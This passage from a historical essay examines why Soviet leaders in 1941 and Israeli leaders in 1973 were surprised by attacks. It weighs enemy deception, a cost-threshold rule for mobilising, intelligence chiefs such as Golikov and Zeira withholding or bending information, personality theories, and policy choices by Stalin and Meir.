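According to Weapons and Warfare, British officials first dismissed the build-up in the east and the accompanying rumours of war as "wishful thinking". They then adopted the theory that Hitler was preparing an ultimatum. Many kept to it even after codebreakers had read German war orders. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which produced the government's agreed estimates, changed its mind on 12 June and concluded that Hitler had decided to attack.

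This is probably the best evidence in Stalin's defence. Able people with better sources than his believed the same false story until ten days before the invasion. They were not fully independent of him, since Göring had fed them the story too, but that strengthens the case that the deception was good. The British example excuses Stalin's judgement in May much better than his judgement on 21 June, when the committee had believed in an attack for nine days and he was still asking whether a German deserter was a provocation.

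### Egypt's exercises and cover stories

Egypt used routine to hide its preparations. Bar-Joseph cites the memoirs of Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, who wrote that the call-up of reservists on 27 September 1973 was the 23rd that year. On 1 October the General Staff moved into its wartime operations room, as it had for earlier exercises. In a speech on 28 September, the anniversary of Nasser's death, Sadat hardly mentioned war.

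Egypt also deceived its Soviet allies. On 2 October it told the Soviet liaison officer that Israel was preparing an operation against Egypt, and it gave him more invented details over the next two days. Aman's analysts also came to believe that Egypt feared an Israeli attack.

There was a lapse in the cover on 4 October, when the national airline, contrary to the plan, began cancelling flights and sending its planes abroad for safety. The war minister, Ismail, ordered it back to normal service the next morning because he feared the changes would give the attack away.

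In the summer of 1972 the army's deputy chief of staff asked Aman's collection department how much notice Israel would get of a large Egyptian operation. The department answered that the preparations should be visible at least four to six days ahead. But it made an exception for times of general tension or large exercises, when the purpose of Egyptian movements might be unclear, and Israel faced both conditions in October 1973.

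Earlier scares, including the alert of the previous spring, had also made Aman less responsive. Bar-Joseph thinks this "cry wolf" effect led Aman to give less weight to the warnings as a whole and to the physical signs. It also reduced trust in good sources whose earlier warnings had not come true, much as happened in Moscow when predicted invasion dates passed. He accepts that the deception distorted the balance of signals and noise on the Egyptian front, but thinks parts of it were crude and that it worked because Aman was ready to believe it.

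### Whether Marwan was a double agent

If Ashraf Marwan was secretly working for Egypt, the deception was far better than this. Eli Zeira became the theory's best-known supporter after the war, and the historian Ahron Bregman, who publicly identified Marwan as the spy in 2002, also argued for it.

They can point out that Marwan's early reports helped to persuade Israel that Egypt would wait for long-range bombers, and that he passed on dates for a war that did not come. His final warning arrived only hours before the attack and gave the wrong time. After Marwan's death in London in 2007, Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, called him a patriot. Mubarak's remark is weak evidence, because an Egyptian government would be reluctant to admit that Nasser's son-in-law had spied for Israel.

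Bar-Joseph's case against the theory seems to me much stronger. Marwan's early reports were true when he made them. When Sadat changed the policy, Marwan reported that too, and he later gave roughly the right season for the war. He gave the wrong hour because he had not heard that it had changed.

Marwan's last warning is the hardest to reconcile with the theory that he was a double agent. A double agent gives away true information to earn trust that his masters can use at the decisive moment. At that moment, Marwan told Israel that it was about to be attacked and how far the Egyptians meant to advance. Egypt would have gained more if he had told Israel nothing. If Bar-Joseph is right that Aman would otherwise have given no warning, Marwan deprived Egypt of complete surprise.

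Both sides have an interest in whether Marwan was a double agent. If he was, Zeira lost to a skilled Egyptian operation and was right to distrust the Mossad's best source. If he was honest, Zeira disregarded accurate reports, and Zamir, who ran the Mossad, served the country well.

### What the Americans concluded

American intelligence was more worried than Aman in the spring of 1973. On 31 May the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that, if diplomacy stayed deadlocked, renewed fighting by the autumn would become "a better than even bet". This was a good forecast, but the bureau did not stick to it. At the end of September it thought the political climate in the Arab states was a reason to doubt that Syria would launch a major attack.

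In its daily bulletin on 5 October, the CIA noted that the Egyptian exercise might be larger and more realistic than earlier ones, but judged that Egypt did not appear to be preparing an offensive. The next morning in Washington, after the war had begun, a committee of the intelligence agencies reported that it could find no hard evidence of a major, coordinated attack.

The Americans' agreement with Aman adds little support to its estimate, because they relied heavily on Aman. Otherwise their example might help Aman more than the British example helps Stalin, since the Americans, unlike the British, did not change their minds in time. The May forecast is more informative because it suggests that the available evidence did allow a different reading. It came from analysts who started with Sadat's political problem and asked what he would do if diplomacy failed.

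### The price of a false alarm

Even an analyst who judges probabilities well cannot demand mobilisation whenever an attack is possible. There is a simple rule for such decisions. Suppose that precautions cost C whether or not the attack comes, and that they avert a loss of L if it does. If the probability of an attack is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Precautions are therefore worth taking when

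p > C ÷ L

If a call-up costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. *These numbers, like those in the next two paragraphs, are invented for illustration.*

A government that mobilises whenever the probability of attack is exactly 5% will do so for nothing 19 times out of 20. Its citizens will probably think it hysterical, but over the long run it breaks even, because 20 call-ups cost as much as the one loss they avert. A string of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the government was wrong to mobilise. An attack can also be unlikely and still justify a call-up. With a threshold of 5%, the 6% from Laplace's rule would have been enough.

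The threshold can be much higher if an alert might itself cause a war, as Stalin feared. Suppose that a war brings a loss of 60 if the army is unprepared and 40 if it is ready, so that readiness still averts a loss of 20, and that an alert adds ten percentage points to the chance of war. The expected loss from the alert is then 1 for the troops plus 4 (10% of 40) for the added risk, and the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Stalin's caution makes more sense on these terms if he was right that an alert could provoke an attack, but Hitler had already decided to attack, so an alert would not have added that risk.

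Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model when to issue an alert. In their model, an analyst uses each new signal to update the probability that the crisis has reached a given stage, then uses that probability to estimate how soon an attack might come. She weighs the drawbacks of an alert now against the risk of waiting for one more signal. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that an attack will come eventually, so "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature!" An alert that leaves less time than the response needs counts as a failure.

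Blum and Paté-Cornell apply the model to the ten days before Pearl Harbor, when the US Navy stopped picking up radio signals from the Japanese carriers. Analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines reported no indication that the fleet had moved. But a fleet on its way to attack Hawaii would probably have kept its radios silent. Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the silence carried considerable information, which the analysts misread.

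Parts of this model fit 1941 well, since the reports that predicted an attack in mid-May may have been premature rather than false. However, an alert in the model cannot change what the enemy does, so the model leaves out Stalin's main worry, that an alert could provoke a German attack.

The lead time Israel needed supports the case of Aman's defenders. Israel's full plan for defending Sinai called for 1,036 tanks, and the general commanding the southern front thought he would need five to seven days to get everything into place. For a war on 6 October, the warning had to come between 29 September and 1 October. Israel had not yet photographed the huge deployment along the canal, and the Soviet families had not begun to leave. The evidence available then was much weaker than it looks in accounts that run up to the last morning. Even so, a call-up on the 4th or 5th would have brought some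 of the reserves to the front in time.

### The missing noise

Wohlstetter's explanation depends on a good deal of noise, but Bar-Joseph found hardly any reassuring reports for 1973, although the collection he used favoured warnings. He adds that material that has come out since he wrote the study has widened the gap between the evidence and Aman's estimate.

A defender of Aman can answer that evidence may be ambiguous without being reassuring. Egypt kept calling up reservists and holding exercises without starting a war, so nobody had to tell the analysts that there would be none. I think this answer is right about the movements of late September, but it is weaker for the Soviet departure, which had no such history.

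In his 2023 preface, Bar-Joseph writes that the signs could only have meant preparation for an attack. His certainty goes too far, and resembles that of Fischhoff's students once they knew who had won. The lack of reassuring information in Aman's digests is better evidence, because its analysts wrote them before the war. Bar-Joseph also found that the analysts made no real attempt to examine whether Egypt was deceiving them, although Aman's collection department had described more than a year earlier how an exercise could hide Egyptian intentions.

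## The view that intelligence chiefs shaped what leaders saw

Some people who saw much the same evidence as Stalin or Zeira were far more alarmed. Bar-Joseph draws on this in a reply to his critics in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018). He argues that if Zeira and his own head of signals intelligence, Yoel Ben-Porat, faced the same mixture of signals and noise and reached different conclusions, the difference must come from the men and not the mixture. On this view, particular people stopped the warnings, and others in the same posts might have let them through.

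Another of Bar-Joseph's examples, Stalin and Zhukov, is weaker, because Zhukov described his own foresight after the war and the General Staff had shared much of Stalin's error. Ben-Porat also spoke with hindsight when he told the Agranat Commission that there had been enough information but that it "did not achieve its effect" (Cohen, 2014, *Israel had enough info to prepare for 1973 Yom Kippur war*). He had an interest in saying so, because his job was to collect intelligence.

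An intelligence chief can tell a leader what the leader wants to hear, impose his own certainty on his organisation, or withhold a fact. Historians of 1941 and 1973 have accused various men of all three, but each charge requires different evidence. To show that a chief flattered the leader, a historian needs evidence that he at least suspected the truth was otherwise. A chief who imposes his certainty on his organisation may be completely sincere. Withholding a fact does harm whether or not the chief is sincere, because the leader cannot take that fact into account.

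### Proskurov and Golikov

Ivan Proskurov, an air force officer, became head of Soviet military intelligence in 1939. He is the hero of Murphy's book because, as Steury puts it, he insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and the secret police shot him in October 1941.

Publishers Weekly summarises Murphy's story as one of fearful subordinates and a single chief who challenged Stalin and died for it. The dates complicate this account because Proskurov lost his post in the same month that Hitler told his generals he had decided to invade, which left him hardly any chance to warn of the invasion as head of intelligence. He was executed four months after it began, so his death cannot have frightened anyone writing reports in the spring of 1941. His dismissal could have, and so could the purge of 1937–39, which, according to Weapons and Warfare, destroyed most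 of the Soviet intelligence networks and eliminated many of the best operatives.

Filipp Golikov replaced him. On 20 March 1941 Golikov signed a report on "scenarios of military operations of the German Army against the USSR", as the Presidential Library translates its title. One scenario, in which three army groups drove towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, was essentially right. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it. He dismissed reports that war would come that spring as disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence.

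It is a little unfair to say that Golikov had the German plan and dismissed it. According to Military Review, that month's intelligence included three versions of the attack, only one of them correct, and Golikov's report added a fourth that the site calls fantastic. Nothing identified the correct version. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, also acknowledges that the reports reaching Stalin were not all consistent.

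Golikov could have written that he did not know which scenario was right and still given a clear warning of war. His own attaché in Berlin, General Tupikov, did something like this on 25 April. Tupikov could not settle on one scenario either, but he reported that Germany's plans treated the Soviet Union as its next enemy and that the clash would certainly come within the year.

It is hard to say whether Golikov believed his conclusion, since he could have written the same report out of conviction or to please Stalin. Weapons and Warfare leaves the question open, stating that he "either accepted Stalin's view or at least pandered to it".

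Steury makes a more serious charge, that Golikov suppressed or altered reports that conflicted with Stalin's preconceptions. A review of Murphy's book in *World War II* magazine describes the same practice. According to Global Village Space, Golikov insisted that all Soviet reports on Nazi plans had gone directly to Stalin. He had every reason to say this, but he was at least partly right. The March report described the attack scenarios, and in later estimates he told Stalin that the number of German divisions on the border was growing.

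The evidence best supports the view that Golikov, at least in his conclusions, told Stalin what he wanted to hear. He probably also doctored or held back some reports. But he did not hide from Stalin that Germany might be about to attack.

### What fear did to the reports

Steury, following Murphy, compares the careers of Proskurov, Golikov and Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence whose agents reported German preparations until the last day. Golikov prospered. Fitin kept his post throughout the war and fell into disgrace afterwards, so telling Stalin the truth was not always fatal. But an ambitious officer could easily see that it was safer to imitate Golikov. The purges had also put inexperienced men in senior posts, where they had little standing to challenge Stalin even if they dared.

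Fitin's memoir gives an idea of how fear affected someone who was trying to be honest. When he was summoned to the Kremlin, he had no doubt that the warning from Berlin was true. He left the meeting doubting his agent, though he had learned only what Stalin thought and nothing new about Germany.

Fear also makes the agreement of subordinates worthless as evidence. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a frank intelligence chief dismisses reports of war as disinformation 80% of the time when they are false and 20% of the time when they are true. His dismissal is then four times as likely if the reports are false, so a leader can take some reassurance from it. A frightened chief dismisses the reports whether they are true or false, so the leader learns nothing from his verdict, even though it looks the same on paper as the frank chief's. Genevieve Lester, one of the reviewers in the roundtable,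 describes how the authoritarianism of leaders such as Stalin led staff to defer to them for their own survival.

Steury still concludes that Stalin "was well-served by his intelligence departments" and that he alone was responsible for ignoring what they told him. This seems to conflict with Steury's account of Golikov, but the state security service reported to Stalin separately, so Golikov could not have kept the warnings from him. Murphy himself remarks that Stalin's most sycophantic officials found it hard "to choke off the constant flow of intelligence reporting."

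Stalin had also removed Proskurov and kept Golikov. If Golikov distorted the intelligence, he did so under incentives Stalin had created. For 1941, then, most of the blame placed on the intelligence chiefs belongs to Stalin. A franker head of the GRU would have written a better report in March, but Stalin's treatment of the June warning from Berlin suggests that he would have rejected it.

### Zeira and Bendman

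Israel is a better case for this explanation. Its ministers had not made it dangerous to predict war, and its intelligence officers risked their careers at most. There is little sign that Zeira told ministers what they wanted to hear. In the spring of 1973 Dayan thought Egypt was preparing to attack, and Zeira repeatedly disagreed with him.

The evidence that Zeira imposed his own certainty is much stronger. In a 2019 book on surprise attacks, Bar-Joseph contrasts him with his predecessor, Aharon Yariv. In *Sudden Attack*, a critical review of the book, David Siman-Tov, a researcher at the Israeli institute INSS, summarises Bar-Joseph's view that Yariv trained his research officers to be cautious and encouraged them to examine their mistakes, while Zeira was arrogant and impatient.

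Aman's estimates changed in the direction one would expect from this. Under Yariv it had recognised that Egypt might want a limited war, but within about four months of Zeira's arrival in October 1972 it rated even sporadic fighting as unlikely. Soviet forces had left Egypt in the meantime, which is another possible cause of the change. The Research Department had already developed the conception under Yariv, and Zeira seems to have made it more rigid.

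Yona Bendman had more direct influence on the written estimates about Egypt. His branch's papers on the Giza meeting and the Scud missiles suggest that he was sure of his theory but not that he was hiding evidence, since they reported facts that did not fit the theory.

Aman's failure to circulate the 26 September warning that Egypt would soon cross the canal is harder to excuse, because Egypt was Bendman's subject. But an analyst who thinks a report worthless may leave it out of a digest, and there is no good evidence that Bendman meant to keep this one from anyone.

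Zeira's certainty reached the cabinet with little opposition. Ginsburg reports that Dayan testified he had never heard an estimate disputing Zeira's and that the officers "were all of one mind". The officers did not all agree, however. Zamir, the head of the Mossad, told the Agranat Commission that the available material pointed to a coming war unless Israel changed its policy drastically. When a judge asked whether the Mossad had seriously discussed the possibility, Zamir answered that it "was not a forum for assessments". He did not regard contradicting Aman as his job, so Zeira did not need to silence the Mossad.

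Some of the trouble was organisational and had nothing to do with anyone's personality. Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal failures of Yom Kippur War* describes poor communication, unclear procedures and overlooked intelligence. On the night of 4 October, Zamir's aide, Alfred Eini, received a telegram from London in which Marwan's handler passed on a clear warning of war. Eini testified that the Mossad had never received a telegram like it, but a full day passed before Zamir met Marwan.

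### The special means of collection

The most damaging evidence against Zeira concerns secret listening devices in Egypt, which Israelis called the special means of collection. The devices remain classified, but the Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) summarises an article in which Bar-Joseph cites a description of them. They ran on batteries and were attached to telephone and cable connections buried in the sand outside Cairo. They reportedly picked up telephone calls, telex traffic and even conversations in the rooms where the equipment stood.

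These devices made Zeira's promise of timely warning credible. Israel's leaders were sure they would have at least 48 hours' notice of an attack, and Meir and Dayan were certain the devices would alert them to any Arab move. Zeira knew the value of such equipment. He had run Aman's collection department in the 1960s and had worked on technology for gathering intelligence at long range in Egypt and Syria.

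A few months before the war, one of the devices accidentally fell into Egyptian hands. Israeli officials feared exposing the others, so they restricted their use and gave Zeira alone the authority to switch them on. When the Egyptian exercise began on 1 October, several officers wanted to use them. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 under cover of an exercise, and Egypt had Soviet backing.

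The Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War* reports that Colonel Menachem Digli controlled the system. Digli testified that he had pressed Zeira all week, and by Ginsburg's account he asked two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday. Aman first used the devices at midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the attack.

Digli testified that he did not expect a war either, but he thought the situation was unusual and that Aman should make the most of the equipment it had. He and Zeira agreed about Egypt but disagreed about whether to check, so the conception cannot fully explain Zeira's refusal.

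The conception probably explains part of the refusal to use the devices, though. Each use risked losing them, and an officer who was nearly certain that Egypt would not attack would expect to learn little from it. Given that belief, it was reasonable to save them for a real emergency. An honest officer could therefore have refused, even though it was a bad decision.

Zeira's failure to tell his superiors that the devices were off is a different matter. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Dayan and Elazar believed the devices were on and had picked up nothing useful. If so, they would have taken the silence as evidence of peace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Elazar put the chance of war at 20%, and that working devices would pick up nothing alarming 95% of the time if no war was coming but only 10% of the time if one was. Silence would then lower his estimate to less than 3%. But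 the devices were off and would have been silent either way, so his estimate should have stayed at 20%. If a call-up is justified whenever the chance of war is above 5%, Elazar would have wrongly decided against one because of what he had been led to believe, even though his reasoning was correct.

How far Zeira deliberately led his superiors to believe the devices were working is still disputed. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* describes his own testimony, which confirms that he wanted them kept off. He justified not reporting this as a principle of command, and Siman-Tov quotes him as saying, "what is my responsibility I don't pass on to my superior officers". This amounts to an admission that he withheld the fact. Bar-Joseph does not accept the justification, and it is a poor one, because Zeira's superiors were making their own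 decisions on the assumption that the devices worked.

Zeira is also accused of answering a direct question falsely. Lester, summarising Bar-Joseph and McDermott's book, says that Zeira lied to senior political leaders. Israel Hayom writes more cautiously that Dayan "may have been misled" when he asked about the devices, and the Agranat Commission suspected as much. Zeira, who died in November 2025, called the commission's findings baseless and complained that it had put all the blame on men in uniform. The others in those conversations, Dayan and Elazar, were not neutral either, since they would look much less negligent if Zeira had deceived them.

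In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz leaves open whether there was deliberate deception and also asks how likely the devices were to have produced a warning. He adapts a line from Genesis in his full title, giving the voice to Dayan and the hands to Zeira, which suggests that Dayan shared the responsibility.

It is uncertain whether the devices would have prevented the surprise. If Ben-Porat was right that Aman already had enough information, Aman might have discounted one more intercept as it had the others, and Zeira would still have interpreted it. The concealment probably mattered more than the lost recordings. If Elazar had known the devices were off, he could have insisted on using them, or called up some reserves because he could no longer count on a warning.

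### Personality and deliberate action

In a 2003 article, Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski tried to explain the behaviour of Aman's leading analysts with a concept from Kruglanski's earlier research, the need for cognitive closure. This is a preference for a firm answer over continued uncertainty, and psychologists measure it with a questionnaire. Kruglanski and Donna Webster had described how people with a strong need for closure "seize" on early information that offers an answer, then "freeze" on that answer and resist anything that would reopen the question.

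Unlike the argument that a theory filters evidence, this one predicts that some people will be much more vulnerable than others who hold the same theory. It fits Zeira fairly well. He was confident, disliked ambiguity, and refused a source of information that might have cast doubt on his estimate. But even Bar-Joseph calls the reasons for Zeira's conduct a mystery that is unlikely to be fully solved.

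Siman-Tov objects to this kind of explanation because no one whose work Bar-Joseph relies on had psychologically analysed these men. Zeira did not take the questionnaire before the war. Researchers have inferred his need for closure from how he behaved in 1973, so using it to explain the same behaviour is circular. To avoid this, they would need evidence about his personality from before he ran Aman, or from decisions unrelated to Egypt.

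Levy and Bar-Joseph (2009), in *Conscious Action and Intelligence Failure*, shift attention from unconscious bias to deliberate acts by officials. An officer may knowingly bend an estimate to please his superior or withhold a fact from him. This explanation depends less on guesses about character, because documents and testimony can show that someone withheld a fact. It fits the case of the special means much better than it fits the estimate that war had a "low" probability, which Zeira apparently believed.

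### The paired cases

Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott took the argument about personality furthest in their 2017 book *Intelligence Success and Failure*. To avoid studying failures alone, they compared two episodes from each of three wars. The first episode in each pair was a surprise, and they asked whether the people responsible did better in the second.

| War | First surprise | Later episode | What happened |
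|---|---|---|---|
| German-Soviet war | German invasion, June 1941 | Battle for Moscow, from October 1941 | Stalin accepted reports that Japan would not attack Siberia and moved troops west |
| Korean War | North Korean invasion, June 1950 | Chinese intervention, autumn 1950 | General Douglas MacArthur disregarded the warnings, and the Chinese routed his forces |
| Yom Kippur War | Egyptian and Syrian attack, 6 October 1973 | Warning of a new Egyptian offensive, 12 October 1973 | Israeli leaders dropped plans to seek a ceasefire and prepared to meet the attack |

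According to Bar-Joseph and McDermott, leaders learn from a surprise unless a strong need for closure or narcissism prevents them. Narcissists take criticism badly and distrust other people. MacArthur is their example of a leader who did not learn, and his intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, contributed to that failure. When American troops captured Chinese soldiers, Willoughby insisted that they were North Koreans. Once it was obvious that Chinese units had entered Korea, he called them volunteers. Of the intelligence chiefs in these cases, Willoughby probably most clearly shaped the evidence to suit his commander.

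Erik Dahl, who has written his own book on intelligence successes, was not persuaded by the part about learning. He points out that the evidence that Stalin learned is largely that he rejected warnings in June and listened to intelligence in October, which is the very change that learning is supposed to explain. He makes a similar complaint about Korea, where a failure to learn might just as well be what needs explaining.

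Jeffrey Friedman, another reviewer, doubts that the paired episodes are similar enough to compare, because judging that Japan will not attack is a different task from judging that Germany will. By October, Stalin also had German armies approaching his capital, which made it easier to give lower priority to a merely possible threat in Siberia. One can add that he badly needed the troops in Siberia, so the report about Japan was good news, and his acceptance of it does not show that he had become more willing to hear bad news.

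Friedman also notes that MacArthur had little to do with the failure to foresee the North Korean invasion. Most American analysts were surprised by it, but there were many warnings of Chinese intervention. MacArthur's later mistake about China therefore did not repeat an earlier one of his own. Officials in Washington share the blame for letting him control the intelligence that reached them.

The Israeli pair is more informative about the role of the chiefs. On 12 October Mossad officials bypassed the usual channels to get a message to Zamir, who was meeting with Meir and her closest advisers. It said that Egypt was preparing a new offensive, and the leaders acted on it. Friedman thinks it helped that they were by then listening to intelligence officers who disagreed with Zeira. Siman-Tov observes that, apart from Zamir's part, the main change Bar-Joseph describes is that Zeira was no longer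 involved in the decisions. This supports the claim that Zeira had been an obstacle, but less strongly than it seems to, because the war had already begun. The leaders could more easily believe that an enemy already attacking them would attack again, and they no longer had to decide whether to disrupt the economy by calling up the reserves.

The theory can also explain opposite outcomes. Joshua Rovner, a third reviewer, asks why a paranoid Stalin distrusted Churchill but not Hitler. Bar-Joseph and McDermott answer that Stalin, beaten as a child, had come to identify with aggressors. They attribute his better judgement before the battle for Moscow to a fear of being wrong again. Rovner writes that if Stalin had failed a second time, they could have blamed his narcissism. Siman-Tov also questions using one set of traits to explain both Stalin's scorn for intelligence and his later eagerness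 to hear it.

Dahl wondered how common such personalities are. McDermott replied with a survey estimate that 7.7% of American men meet the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder at some point in their lives, and argued that the rate is probably higher in politics. But if the disorder is that common, many leaders who were never caught by surprise must have had it too. Friedman and Keren Yarhi-Milo both note that every case in the book begins with a failure, so readers cannot learn from it how often such people succeed.

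Rovner suggests a simpler cause, which he calls victory fever. Stalin thought his pact with Hitler was a great diplomatic success, MacArthur had just made a triumphant landing at Inchon, and Zeira had reassured the government before and apparently been right. McDermott thought this was the most promising suggestion in the reviews. Zeira's success was the May 1973 alert, which ended quietly and also strengthened Bendman's confidence. An officer with no unusual need for certainty might have drawn the same encouragement from it.

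## The view that leaders knew the risk and chose to run it

Some historians argue that Stalin and Meir knew an attack was possible and held back for reasons of policy. Stalin was afraid of provoking Germany, while Meir wanted to avoid negotiations on terms she disliked and to keep American support. These historians doubt the premise of the explanations so far, that both leaders would have prepared for war if they had understood that it was coming.

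### Stalin's fear of provoking a war

The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, in *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion* (1989), argues that Stalin knew a good deal about the German build-up and knew how weak his own forces were. He needed time, so he tried to appease Hitler and hoped to draw him into talks. He most feared that Britain might make peace with Germany. Stalin was sure that Hitler would not fight on two fronts, so he thought Germany would attack in 1941 only after a deal with London.

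British behaviour that spring seemed to confirm this fear. In April the ambassador, Cripps, warned the Soviet government in an unauthorised memorandum that if the war dragged on, Britain might be tempted to settle with Germany and leave it free to expand eastwards. Cripps meant to frighten Moscow into moving closer to Britain. But Churchill's warning arrived a few days later, and together the two messages looked like an attempt to push the Soviet Union into the war.

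In May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Britain on a peace mission of his own. The British government said almost nothing about it, and the Soviet ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, concluded that the cabinet was seriously considering an offer. Cripps went home in early June, taking his wife and hinting that he might not return. British newspapers filled with talk of a Soviet-German war. Maisky complained that the Foreign Office was behind the stories, and it had in fact briefed the press. Gorodetsky reads the TASS statement of 13 June as a reply to this campaign, meant mainly to assure Berlin that Moscow was not negotiating with Britain.

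During the same days, Zhukov and Timoshenko asked permission to put the troops on alert and move them to the frontier. Stalin answered, "That means war!" He seems to have meant it literally. Russia's mobilisation in 1914 had helped bring on a war with Germany, and he thought another mobilisation could do the same.

Better information did influence Stalin a little. On 16 June Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, read Maisky a detailed list of German deployments from decoded messages. Maisky then had to correct the reassuring reports he had been sending Moscow. On 18 and 19 June the Soviet air and ground forces received orders to take precautions, and the Baltic and northern fleets went on alert. Yet the fear that Britain would make a deal with Germany persisted after the invasion began. The diplomat Maxim Litvinov recalled that everyone in Moscow had thought the British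 fleet was on its way to help Hitler attack Leningrad.

Gorodetsky makes Stalin's caution look far more reasonable than it does in the usual account, in which Stalin simply refused to listen. But his evidence is mostly British documents and Soviet memoirs, and he acknowledges that there was no direct testimony about what Stalin intended. His account also separates policy from perception less clearly than it first appears to. Stalin accepted the danger of being unready because he thought preparing was more dangerous, which was true only if Hitler had not yet decided to attack.

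### Suvorov's claim that Stalin was about to attack

A much more radical theory came from a Soviet military intelligence officer who defected to Britain in 1978 and wrote under the name Viktor Suvorov. In a 1985 article and later in the book *Icebreaker*, he claimed that Stalin was preparing to attack Germany, probably on 6 July 1941, and that Hitler struck first. If he was right, Stalin's policy would explain almost all of the disaster, because the Germans would have caught an army arranged for attack and unable to defend itself.

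Suvorov pointed to the huge, secret movement of Soviet troops towards the border. The Red Army had stripped its old fortified line and neglected trenches, anti-tank ditches and barbed wire on the new frontier. He also argued that so many troops could not stay at the border through the winter or easily go back, so Stalin must have meant to use them. He considered the TASS statement a cover. He admitted that nobody had seen the plan of attack, which he thought Stalin had destroyed.

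Most historians reject the theory, and Gorodetsky's article is largely a reply to it. The offensive in Soviet doctrine was a counter-offensive that would carry the war onto an invader's territory. Soviet troops moved in waves in April, May and mid-June, as one would expect if Moscow was reacting to the German build-up in the east, which grew from 34 divisions in mid-March to 124 by 22 June. The Soviets had stripped their old defensive line because they were putting a great deal of labour and material into a new one further west.

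Gorodetsky also caught Suvorov misquoting his sources. Suvorov quotes the Soviet general V. Zemskov as writing that the army had to defend with the reserves it had meant for "the offensive". Zemskov's original text says "the counterattack".

Steury adds that few historians think the Red Army, short of equipment and damaged by the purges, was ready for a major offensive. Germany's chief of staff, Franz Halder, did not expect one. "After all, we cannot expect them to do us the favor of attacking," he said when explaining the case for invasion.

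Zhukov and Timoshenko's mid-May draft plan for a pre-emptive strike is better evidence than Suvorov's argument about barbed wire. It shows that the generals considered attacking first, but not that Stalin agreed. His attempts to open talks with Berlin in the last hours before the invasion are easier to understand if he still hoped to avoid a war.

The theory has lasted partly because it is politically useful. It became popular in Germany in the late 1980s, during a bitter public argument over the Nazi past, because it made Hitler's invasion look like a preventive war. Steury notes that Russian extremists have their own version, in which Stalin saw the German attack coming and massed his army to strike first.

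### Sadat's offer and Meir's refusal

The evidence for the policy explanation is stronger in the 1973 case, because Israeli and American archives contain records of what the leaders said to one another. The Israeli historian Yigal Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, begins with Meir's broadcast on the first evening of the war, in which she said, "We were not surprised." He thinks this was true of her and her closest colleagues. In his view, they had turned down a chance to negotiate, knowing that war was the likely alternative.

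Sadat's national security adviser, Hafez Ismail (not the war minister, Ahmed Ismail), met his American counterpart, Henry Kissinger, secretly for two days at the end of February 1973. Ismail suggested that Egypt might settle for recognition of its sovereignty over Sinai, with Israeli troops leaving only gradually. He also indicated that Egypt could make a deal before Syria and Jordan did. Kissinger told President Nixon that until then he had no idea how to reach an agreement, but added, "I now see a glimmer of how we might do it."

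On 9 March Kissinger outlined an arrangement to the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Egyptian forces would be stationed mainly near the canal, Israeli forces would keep certain strategic points, possibly for many years, and most of Sinai between them would be demilitarised. At first Kissinger wanted to know only whether Israel would drop its demand to annex about a third of the peninsula. Rabin spent two hours trying to persuade Meir, but she refused and later called the idea "Kissinger's cockroach."

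Historians disagree about how much Egypt was offering. Doran, in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, describes a harder position, in which Israel had to leave all the land it took in 1967 before the two countries could have normal relations. Someone in Meir's office wrote at the time that the flexibility existed only in Kissinger's mind. Kissinger told Nixon in a memo of 6 March that Egypt's opening positions were no different from before. Kipnis thinks he toned the memo down because he already knew Meir was against him.

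Kipnis's best argument is that the agreements Egypt and Israel signed after the war closely followed the March outline. The agreements show that the outline was workable, but they are weaker evidence that it would have worked in the spring of 1973, because the war changed what Israel would give up and made it easier for Sadat to compromise.

The Israeli election due on 30 October gave Meir another reason to wait. Kissinger's timetable would have produced a public statement of principles two or three months before the vote. Six days before the war, she sent him word that "a time of elections is not convenient for serious discussion". By then Kissinger had agreed to start discussions in January 1974.

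Nobody told Sadat enough to make waiting attractive. He did not know that Kissinger had given Israel an outline, or that Dayan had been ready since June to accept Egyptian sovereignty over Sinai in return for security arrangements, provided talks began after the election. Meir and Dayan nevertheless assumed he would wait. On 3 October Dayan still thought the Egyptians would prefer another round of diplomacy to fighting. Kipnis calls this assumption the "political conception", and it undermines his claim that the leaders were not surprised. They had accepted that war would probably come at some point, but that week they misjudged Sadat much as Aman did.

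### Why Israel would not strike first

Israel had won in 1967 by destroying the Egyptian air force on the ground. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Elazar asked for another pre-emptive strike, and Dayan and Meir refused.

Doran traces the refusal to August 1970, when Israel accepted a ceasefire with Egypt after more than a year of fighting along the canal. In return, Nixon promised to keep supplying Israel with arms and not to press it into withdrawals it had not negotiated. He also insisted that Israel never appear responsible for breaking the ceasefire. According to Kipnis, Kissinger warned again in December 1972 against striking first, and Meir gave him her word that Israel would not. The generals did not know about her promise, but from the following spring they were planning for a war that the enemy would start.

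Explaining her decision to the Agranat Commission, Meir said that her "heart was drawn" to a first strike, but that she was almost certain the American airlift of weapons would not have come if Israel had struck first. In November 1973 she told her ministers much the same, according to the Israel State Archives, adding that "weak people have nothing to hope for in this world." She was defending herself both times, but her account is supported by the promise she made to Washington on the morning the war began that Israel would not attack first.

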